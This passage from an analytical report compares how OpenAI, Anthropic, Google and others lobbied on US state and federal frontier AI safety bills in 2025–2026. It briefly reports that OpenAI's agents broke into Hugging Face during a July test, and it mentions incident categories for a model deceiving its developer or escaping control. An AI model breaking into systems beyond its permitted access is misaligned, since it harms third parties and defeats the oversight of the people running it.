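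*The State AI Law War*, an analysis by a California technology lawyer (Tokmakov, 2026), reports that no other major developer endorsed SB 53. That includes Google, Meta and Microsoft, though the lack of an endorsement does not show that each of them opposed the bill. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53* reported that two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress, lobbied against it. A trade group's lobbying is poor evidence of what any one member wants.

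OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode and a persistent critic of OpenAI, says the company worked consistently to weaken both SB 1047 and SB 53. He knows the negotiations well because he worked on SB 53, but he is also a party to the dispute. The New Republic reported that OpenAI subpoenaed him for documents about the bill and its possible effects on the company.

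### New York: aligning the stricter bill with the weaker one

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California had finished work on SB 53, and companies had six months to seek changes before Governor Hochul signed the New York bill. According to Calvin, quoted in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), OpenAI weakened the bill, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law.

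A group of more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign New York's AI safety bill unchanged. She signed a rewritten version that was much more favourable to technology companies, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. Tokmakov lists New York's law among those Anthropic backed.

OpenAI asked New York to loosen its rules to match California's. It could have sought uniformity by asking California to adopt New York's stricter rules instead, so it wanted lighter duties as well as uniform ones.

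Lehane spoke openly about working through governors. He told Politico that they were "incredibly important", and that Newsom and Hochul were particularly sensitive to the risk that their states would lose part of the AI economy if a law was too strict. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one interest had engineered the governor's decisions.

Lehane (2026), writing in February, presented the two laws as a success in *AI raises the stakes for national security*. He called the process "harmonization" and said California and New York were helping to create a de facto national standard. He argued that states acting alone often end up holding companies liable after the damage is done, but preventing the worst risks takes expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has.

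### Illinois: from a liability shield to audits

That argument looks less disinterested because OpenAI went on to back an Illinois bill, SB 3444, in April 2026 that would have limited developers' liability for disasters. A frontier developer with a published safety plan would not have been liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that the protection extended to disasters involving biological and nuclear weapons.

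OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill and repeated the argument against a patchwork of state requirements, according to Quartz (2026). A spokesperson said the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The company instead backed SB 3261, which would have required public plans for safety and child protection, created a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

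Two law professors whom Munis interviewed also criticized SB 3444, the bill that OpenAI supported. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law usually holds companies responsible for very dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that companies would get nearly total protection in exchange for a weak duty. The bill required a safety plan but had no mechanism to enforce that requirement.

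About a month later, OpenAI endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which required annual third-party audits. The company called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Anthropic was still supporting a competing bill in May, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With 'Reverse Federalism' Strategy* reported, but it eventually backed SB 315 too. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028.

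Calvin had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois for a copy of the California and New York laws without audits. He told Politico that the company's conduct before Illinois had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", but that its approach in Illinois looked more like "a deliberate reset". His assessment is stronger evidence than praise from an ally would be. In making it, he did not retract his account of the earlier bills, and he suggested that OpenAI might have realized some of its tactics were not working.

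### How reverse federalism is meant to work

Lehane calls the new strategy reverse federalism. Under his plan, several large states act before Congress and pass matching laws on frontier safety. Together, these laws work as a national standard because every major developer has to follow them. Congress can later write that standard into federal law.

Lehane justified the plan to Politico by saying that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, so the only open question was what kind of rules they would pass. He modelled it on the technology industry's campaign for state privacy laws, in which lobbyists secured nearly identical statutes across the country while Congress failed to act. Privacy advocates widely saw those statutes as favouring the industry, particularly because they did not let individuals sue. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules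 this time.

Reverse federalism has the same aim as OpenAI's March 2025 proposals, a single set of requirements, but no longer depends on the federal government to override state laws. Lehane said the states could create the standards that OpenAI had first wanted at the federal level. OpenAI also changed the substance of its position by accepting compulsory audits.

The plan leaves open who may raise the standard. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed the standard's essential elements as a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane warned states against "policy creep" beyond these and said they should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Yet audits were on his list only because Illinois had gone beyond California and New York. If every state had followed his February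 advice to match the existing laws, the standard would not have included audits.

### Massachusetts and Anthropic's stricter bills

Anthropic wants each state to go further than the last. Tokmakov, drawing on a Politico report, describes the company's support for California's SB 53, then for bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. Fernandez explained why: "Transparency and self-reporting, we don't believe are sufficient anymore."

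The Massachusetts rules were part of a large economic development bill (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate No. 3224*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that they would have required large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risk every four months.

The Massachusetts evaluations would have differed from Illinois audits in what they examined as well as how often. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors in Illinois check whether a company complies with its own safety framework. A developer could therefore pass by following a weak framework. The Massachusetts evaluators would have examined the models, so they might have found a danger that the company's framework had missed.

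Anthropic endorsed the bill and campaigned for it. It paid for a poll, MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models to mitigate risks* (2026), which reported broad support for state safety rules and a preference for government oversight over companies policing themselves. Because Anthropic had an interest in the result, the poll is better evidence of the company's lobbying effort than of public opinion.

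OpenAI and Google objected to a proposed Massachusetts requirement for independent model evaluations. OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the final bill on 18 and 19 August, asking them to copy Illinois's annual audits instead (Drecksler, 2026, *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*). OpenAI warned of "fragmented oversight" and later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. Google objected that there were no agreed testing standards yet, so both the results and what counted as compliance would be uncertain. In early September, the negotiators still had to decide whether to keep the requirement.

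Google's objection resembles what Sherman and Dempsey had written about SB 1047 two years earlier, but Anthropic no longer found it persuasive. Amodei had told Newsom in August 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once companies had established better practices. Anthropic's 2026 support for regular evaluations roughly fits that timetable, so the company can claim some consistency even though it now accepts far more than Dempsey did.

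The Massachusetts endorsement is also worth taking seriously because an outside evaluation three times a year would probably have been a new burden for Anthropic, whereas SB 53 mostly required things the company already did. A rich company with a large safety staff could still bear that burden more easily than a smaller rival.

### OpenAI's California requests in August and September 2026

On 21 August, days after objecting to the Massachusetts evaluations, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. The incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI had revealed it voluntarily.

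OpenAI wanted California's law to cover models during training and evaluation, before release. Developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents, such as breaking into another organization's computers, and maintain stronger security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, as saying this could create a "moat" around established firms. New competitors would have to spend heavily on staff and monitoring. Kimura also thought the safeguards might be necessary.

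The objection that regulation would shield large firms from competition depends on whom the new duties would cover. SB 53's strictest rules already exempt most start-ups, and the new ones would too unless legislators extended them further. Companies just above the law's revenue threshold would have the most to fear.

Calvin welcomed the specific proposal because policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before its release. He called OpenAI's description of itself as a supporter of SB 53 "a little funny" and thought reverse federalism looked like ordinary federalism. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while opposing sensible rules. He noted that some of those now requesting regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

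OpenAI went further on 9 September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 sets registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 requires companion chatbots to have age checks, parental controls, risk assessments and other protections for young people.
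- AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines for making it, to screen orders under federal standards.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. In July he had warned about policy creep, but now he wrote that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He wanted states to keep raising standards until Congress acted.

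Endorsing the four bills was a smaller concession than it may appear, because only SB 1119 would place its main duties on companies like OpenAI. The others chiefly regulate auditors, assessors and DNA suppliers. All four had also already passed the legislature. The Assembly approved SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, ten days before the endorsement, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, which now lists the bill as law. The support could still have mattered, because Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign, and he had vetoed SB 1047.

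### The positions bill by bill

A dash in the table means that published accounts do not establish the company's position. The company may still have lobbied privately or through a trade group.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Sought changes, then leaned towards support | Opposed | Opposed | Wrote to lawmakers; exact position unclear | Musk supported it personally |
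| California SB 53, 2025 | Sought another way to comply; supported it after signing | Supported | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Sought changes; later listed it among laws it had supported | Supported | – | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Supported | Opposed | – | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Supported | Supported | – | – | – | – |
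| Massachusetts evaluations, 2026 | Opposed; asked for annual audits instead | Supported | Opposed | – | – | – |
| Four California bills, September 2026 | Supported | – | – | – | – | – |

### What letters show that speeches do not

It is harder to be vague in a letter on a bill than in Senate testimony, where an executive can say that AI needs regulation without saying which duties the company would accept. Dempsey asked for 15 days to report incidents because he thought a 72-hour deadline would distract the people responding to them. Anthropic made a specific concession when it supported SB 315, which has a 72-hour deadline.

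Readers can also use the dates of letters to correct companies' later accounts. In September 2026, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. Each item is defensible, but before SB 53 passed, OpenAI had asked California for another way to comply with the state's rules. It had also pressed New York to weaken the RAISE Act, and had objected to the Massachusetts evaluations three weeks before Lehane wrote. Of the four, SB 315 is the only one that OpenAI publicly supported before the legislature had finished work on it and without a known request to reduce its main requirement.

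Companies write letters to influence officials, and these letters can leave out what executives say in private. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in a letter that it strongly supported SB 1119. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, Altman had tried to speak to the governor around the same time to influence the legislation. The letter does not show what he wanted to change.

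## Positions on federal bills to override state law, 2025 and 2026

A company that dislikes a state bill can ask legislators to change it, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in California, or ask the federal government to override it. It is harder to establish who wanted an override, because trade associations did much of the lobbying for the 2025 moratorium and one of the most detailed texts of 2026 was a leaked confidential draft.

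### Who wanted the 2025 moratorium

Three of the six developers had asked for preemption before the House put a moratorium into its budget bill. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* compared the companies' March 2025 submissions to the White House and found that OpenAI, Google and Meta had requested it. Meta asked the federal government to override state laws that "conflict with the Administration's pro-innovation agenda", a test that depends on the policies of whoever is president. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption in their submissions.

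Obsolete argues that the moratorium went further than many of the main companies had asked, because it included no federal framework, not even a non-binding one. The difference was small for OpenAI because the federal scheme it had proposed was voluntary.

OpenAI's executives defended preemption while the Senate was considering the moratorium. Lehane supported it on LinkedIn. At a live recording of the podcast *Hard Fork*, Altman said that some regulation was still necessary but that a patchwork of state laws "would probably be a real mess". He doubted that lawmakers could keep up with AI, since a detailed rule might be out of date by the time officials finished writing it. He preferred adaptable rules aimed at risky capabilities. His objection to slow, detailed statutes is fair, but it also applies to a ten-year ban on state laws.

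Two trade associations went further than most of their members did in public. TechNet, whose members included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, proposed a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". INCOMPAS, whose members included Microsoft, Google and Meta, lobbied the Senate for the ten-year ban. Its chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, said it was necessary to prevent differing state rules and called the policy "equally important in the race against China".

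AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI* attributed the INCOMPAS campaign to the companies themselves. It drew on a Financial Times report and said the companies would not comment. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* used the same report and also cited unnamed sources who said that lobbyists for the technology companies were pushing the Senate to act.

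Membership of an association is weak evidence of what a company wants. Anthropic, for example, belonged to TechNet while its chief executive publicly argued against the moratorium. The evidence that Google and Meta wanted preemption is stronger because both had requested it under their own names. Meta had also given tens of millions of dollars to American Edge, a group that advertised in favour of the moratorium.

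Microsoft's position is the least clear of the six. An industry lobbyist told Obsolete that the large technology companies all wanted the moratorium but feared that asking for it openly would look greedy. The lobbyist was anonymous and speaking for many companies, so this is weak evidence about any one of them. Obsolete also reports that Microsoft never formally opposed SB 1047, though the company preferred a national law.

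| Company | Request to the White House, March 2025 | Public position during the moratorium debate | Groups that backed a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption, with a voluntary federal scheme | Supported preemption in general | TechNet |
| Google | Preemption, with a national framework | Would not comment on the lobbying | TechNet, INCOMPAS |
| Meta | Preemption of laws that conflict with Trump's agenda | Would not comment on the lobbying | TechNet, INCOMPAS, American Edge |
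| Microsoft | Did not mention preemption | Would not comment on the lobbying | INCOMPAS |
| Anthropic | Did not mention preemption | Opposed the moratorium | TechNet |
| xAI | – | People were still trying to get Musk to take a position in late June | – |

### Amodei's case against it

Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times in June 2025. He sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument". Without a federal plan, he wrote, the moratorium would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

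Anthropic's CEO wanted a national transparency standard instead. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies and gave independent researchers advanced access to their models, although no federal law required them to. He compared safety tests to wind tunnel trials, which expose an aircraft's defects before anyone flies in it.

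Amodei therefore accepted part of the argument against a patchwork of state laws but rejected the policy its supporters drew from it. His alternative, a transparency standard, was also weaker than what he proposed in 2023, when he told the Senate that powerful new models should have to pass tests before release. Under a transparency standard, a company can publish an alarming result and still release the model.

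The article hurt Anthropic politically. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the White House was annoyed with the company for lobbying against the moratorium and other policies. Because Anthropic risked the administration's goodwill, it probably meant what it said, at least about that bill.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump's order of 11 December 2025 had the defect Amodei had complained about, because a successful federal lawsuit would remove a state law without putting a federal rule in its place. But an executive order needs no votes in Congress, so the companies had less reason to take sides, and their views have to be inferred from what they did before and after it.

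Google, Meta and OpenAI had already asked for federal preemption. But two months after the order, OpenAI's Lehane praised the California and New York laws as the beginning of a national standard, and in the spring the company endorsed the Illinois audit law. It would be odd for a company to help build a standard out of state laws that it hoped a court would strike down. Anthropic backed the same three laws and asked states for stricter ones. This suggests that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was relying on the order, though not that either opposed it. Any similar inference about Microsoft or xAI would be a guess.

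### Two federal proposals in June 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law. OpenAI announced its plan on 3 June in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The full text, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), presents federal legislation as the last stage of reverse federalism. Anthropic (2026) called its plan the Advanced AI Framework.

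| Clause | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Frontier developers, with no figures given | More than 10²⁵ training operations, plus AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
| Publication | A safety framework and transparency reports | A safety framework, reports on significant new models, and a risk report at least every six months |
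| Outside checks | Annual audit of compliance; periodic technical assessments by certified bodies | Regular examination by an independent evaluator, who publishes a review |
| Government testing | Compulsory before release, once the federal testing centre is ready | A long-term aim; private evaluators come first |
| Incident reports | Incidents involving deployed models, with no deadline given | Within 15 days |
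| Power to block a model | None | Several options, some of them through a court |
| State laws overridden | Those on the same frontier safety risks | Those on functions that a sufficiently strong federal law covers |

Both plans would require outside checks, protect whistleblowers and make companies guard their models against theft. They also name similar dangers, including AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI wrote that liability law should not give companies "blanket safe harbors", less than two months after it supported the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for disasters.

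OpenAI's main new idea was compulsory testing by CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates models. It would work like this:

1. Congress would make CAISI permanent and give it money, specialist staff and access to classified computers.
2. Once CAISI could do the work, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release.
3. CAISI would assess each model's abilities and safeguards, and recommend changes. It could not approve or block a release.
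4. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them.
5. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for example because it lacked staff, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

The fifth step makes the scheme depend heavily on CAISI's budget. Under OpenAI's plan, a company could release a model that CAISI was too short-staffed to examine in time, whereas a drug company must wait for the FDA's approval even when the agency is running late.

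OpenAI's clause on incidents soon looked too narrow because it covered only deployed models and would have missed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later asked California to close the same gap in the state's law. Anthropic's definition also covered models that had not been deployed, but it counted a loss of control only if somebody died or was hurt. A break-in like this one would have counted only under another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

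Anthropic was less definite about its main idea, the power to stop a dangerous model. It offered legislators a set of options and said they could begin with a lighter version. In the fullest one, a government agency would act after finding any of four failures:

- The developer had not published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
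- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also said legislators could restrain the agency by making it go to court for each remedy or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second restriction, the agency could not act against a model its staff thought dangerous if the developer and a qualified evaluator both disagreed. The outcome would then depend heavily on who chose and paid the evaluator, so Anthropic suggested that agencies might rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

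### Preemption by risk and by function

OpenAI wanted Congress to preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. This was a change from March 2025, when it had offered voluntary cooperation in return for preemption. States would keep their power over child protection, energy and education about AI, among other things.

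Anthropic would have let Congress override state rules only on specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. For example, a federal law might require companies to test models for their ability to help with cyberattacks, while a state law lets victims of such attacks sue the developer. The state law would survive under Anthropic's wording because it performs a different function, even though it deals with the same risk. It might not survive under OpenAI's. Anthropic added that courts should resolve any doubt in favour of the states.

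Anthropic also said that Congress should preempt nothing unless the federal rules met or exceeded "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". This condition is less demanding than it sounds, because the strongest measures are on a list of options and, under the same framework, legislators may start with something lighter. A company and its critics could easily disagree about whether a given bill was strong enough, as happened in October.

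### Which plan is closer to a licence

Neither company proposed requiring developers to get permission to train a model or to stay in business. In 2023 Altman had asked for a revocable licence, tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. The blueprint keeps the audits and the tests but does not require models to pass the tests.

OpenAI's plan is closer to licensing in its timing, because a government office would examine every model above some threshold before its public release. Anthropic's is closer in the power it gives the government, which could ban further releases until a company corrects its failures, much like suspending a licence. That power matters more than timing, because a licence is only a formality if the government can't refuse or withdraw it. In ordinary circumstances, though, Anthropic's scheme resembles American car regulation, in which manufacturers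 certify that their own new cars meet federal standards and the regulator can order a recall if it finds a defect.

Anthropic had also moved less from its starting point. In 2023, it proposed to the NTIA that deployment be halted when a model exceeded a risk threshold without adequate safeguards. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have more authority to block or deter deployment than existing law or the proposals then in Congress provided.

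In Washington the same month, Altman explained the limits of OpenAI's offer. He asked members of Congress for more money for testing at the Commerce Department, and for specialists there in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. But he urged them to reject any requirement for federal approval before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, which relied on people familiar with his message. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said afterwards that he and Altman had discussed a "light touch" framework.

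The blueprint would eventually make government testing compulsory, which contradicts The Next Web's description of the visit as an attempt to keep it voluntary. Throughout 2025 and 2026, Altman opposed a government veto. OpenAI now again supported the compulsory testing he had proposed in his 2023 testimony, but not the consequences he had attached to it.

### When the government held back models anyway

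While the companies debated a government power to block models, the administration was already blocking them. The export-control order of 12 June 2026 that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 also covered its Mythos model. Anthropic complied, but wrote in a blog post that the government should block a model only through a fair and transparent evaluation. It got both models back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

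So both companies accepted a form of prior approval that neither had proposed. OpenAI's compliance is weak evidence of its preferences, because a company will hesitate to refuse a request from officials who can use export controls against it. Anthropic's answer was at least consistent with its framework, which says that no developer should suffer for reasons unrelated to the risks of its models. Anthropic had reason to worry about such treatment. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, after the department had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk.

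Anthropic was asking for the government to have more power over AI companies while in a dispute with it over how officials were using their existing power. This helps explain why so much of Anthropic's framework concerns limits on the regulator.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI in 2026

Google proposed a third model for federal law in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, an industry-funded body under federal oversight. American stockbrokers already work under such an arrangement. They pay for FINRA, which writes and enforces their rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Unlike Google's hub-and-spoke plan of 2023, the proposal would give frontier models a dedicated overseer. It would also give the industry more influence over that overseer than OpenAI or Anthropic had suggested.

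Meta's March 2025 request is still its clearest statement on overriding state laws. Microsoft's most specific public position on licensing developers is still its September 2023 testimony. Its main public contribution to the federal debate since then was Smith's appearance before Cruz's committee in 2025. Musk's company, xAI, has the smallest public record of the six. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and now takes part in these discussions in its place.

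Most of the companies did accept some voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general). Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Microsoft) must now set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

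Meta and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors, although neither had endorsed the state laws that require less. The agreement commits them to comparatively little, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise does not face statutory penalties, and the auditors are due to start before the government has settled minimum standards for the controls they might examine. Such an agreement also cannot override a state law, so the companies that wanted preemption still needed Congress.

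### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, described an unfinished 37-page text, last edited on 29 September. Its findings section was empty, the penalty amounts were not yet set, and one of the suggested titles was the AEGIS Act. Rijo treated the link to Anthropic as unconfirmed because the document does not name the company, but Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, acknowledged the text within days.

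The obvious comparison is with the FRONTIER Act:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Who can suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| First period of suspension | 45 days | 45 days |
| Outside evaluators | A federal licence for those assessing the largest developers | Registration with Commerce; evaluators certify themselves |
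| State rules overridden | Duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Duties on safety disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The draft's computing threshold was ten times lower, which made it stricter in that respect. Evaluators would have examined the models every 180 days and reported any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

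The controversial part was the procedure for stopping a model. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and it had to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have had to make its own case to the court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that the judges would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public.

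### The objections

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noticed that it required the court to weigh the harm from blocking a model but did not mention the harm from failing to block it. He also thought it would leave things worse than existing law does. State courts can sometimes order a company to stop doing something dangerous, and the draft was written to prevent them from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. If he is right, Anthropic had proposed to remove one way of getting an emergency order and make the remaining one hard to use.

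Charlie Bullock expected unlicensed evaluators to compete on price and leniency, much as he had said about the auditors in Illinois. Anthropic's framework had warned about this four months earlier, calling it "evaluator shopping".

Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators, or for what counts as a safe model. With the state laws overridden as well, only Congress could have tightened the rules. Anthropic expects AI to advance quickly, which makes this objection hard for it to answer. In June it had told legislators that they could start with lighter enforcement and revisit the choice later, and suggested that an agency might use rulemaking to keep the requirements current. Its draft included the lighter enforcement but not the agency rulemaking, which would have been the easiest way to revisit it.

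These critics all want strong regulation, and they were judging an unfinished text. Hashim did consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research. But the critics' main charge does not depend on their preferences, because it follows from comparing the draft with Anthropic's own statements. In June the company asked for stronger blocking powers than any bill in Congress contained, yet by the end of September it was circulating a draft whose blocking powers were weaker than those in a bill already introduced. Anthropic had also said that Congress should preempt state law only in exchange for rules at least as strong as the strongest in its framework. The draft relies on a judge's order under a demanding test, which is much weaker than the agency powers that were the framework's strongest option.

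### Anthropic's reply

Cimino answered in a long public statement. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced most of it with hostile comments. Cimino said that lawmakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, that Anthropic had shared this version with a few congressional offices, and that it did not contain everything the company wanted in law.

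He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and make rules about a company's ability to shut down a model. He said the draft already preserved state laws on child protection and whistleblowers, as well as ordinary liability law. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI bill that didn't limit regulation somewhere.

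He defended the use of a court, arguing that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse and that judges already act quickly in emergencies over workplace safety or dangerous chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that a judge can sensibly weigh costs against benefits for those ordinary dangers, but that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to suspend a model first and argue about it in court afterwards. He wrote that the Fable 5 episode had shown the government could already do this, though in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies.

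Anthropic's framework had included an option close to Mowshowitz's procedure. It let the agency impose provisional remedies when a catastrophe was imminent, which would lapse if a court did not uphold them. That would also have met Cimino's concern about abuse, but he did not explain why the draft relied on a court from the start.

It is also unclear how far the draft would have protected Anthropic. Stanciuc reported that it barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. Cimino said it would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. If Cimino is right, the administration could still have repeated what it did in June.

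Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the thresholds for deaths and damage from California law, but that it was probably time to look at them again.

Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task by turning a set of concepts into a complete document with preemption language that was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he maintained Anthropic's position had not changed and said he would join the company's state and federal lobbying himself in the coming months.

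His explanation is plausible for the preemption clause, which Cimino had also disowned. It is less plausible for the blocking procedure, which Cimino had defended as a deliberate balance. A draft circulated in confidence is also better evidence of what a company would settle for than a public framework, because people usually open a negotiation by asking for more than they expect to get. Mowshowitz took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would accept a weak law. Cimino's remark about reluctant members of Congress suggests another possibility, that the company had made concessions in advance to get a bill moving. On either reading, Anthropic was prepared to give up state safety laws in exchange for less than it had demanded in June.

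### The stalled Senate bill

The dispute over courts and agencies also affected a bill with more powerful sponsors. In September 2026 Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating the Senate draft that would have paired preemption with a power to block unsafe models. As Stan described it, developers would have had a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and a company could have gone to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. That would have put the burden of going to court on the company, whereas Anthropic's draft put it on the government.

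Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce the bill within a week, but they did not. Thune named two obstacles in an interview with Kight (2026), published as *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*. The bill's text let companies choose whether to have their models tested before release, but Democrats wanted to make testing compulsory. Maria Cantwell also wanted to let the Commerce Department write rules, which Thune feared would give the executive branch too much authority.

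The Republican text had weaker testing requirements for developers than OpenAI had proposed in June. A senator who wanted compulsory federal tests before release could have cited OpenAI's blueprint. Anthropic's draft, however, gave the Commerce Department no power to set safety standards through rulemaking.

The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the two parties still did not agree on the bill and that his committee could take it up only in the lame-duck session after the election. Neither obstacle that Thune had described came from a company.

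In late October, Newsquawk, summarizing an article in the Washington newsletter Punchbowl, said that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, which would have made it stricter. The company also objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power", apparently a continuing ability to have models stopped, and removing that power would have made the bill weaker.

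The two objections Punchbowl reported are believable because they match the leaked draft, which had detailed disclosure rules and allowed only a judge to suspend a model. Punchbowl's sources were anonymous, though, and senators or their staff have an interest in blaming others for a failed negotiation. The objections cannot be the whole explanation, because Cruz had reported a disagreement between the parties several weeks earlier.

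## Lobbying budgets and election spending

Anonymous sources blamed Anthropic for holding up the Senate bill, but outsiders have little evidence to check such claims against. Spending is one of the few parts of private lobbying that companies have to disclose.

### What a lobbying report contains

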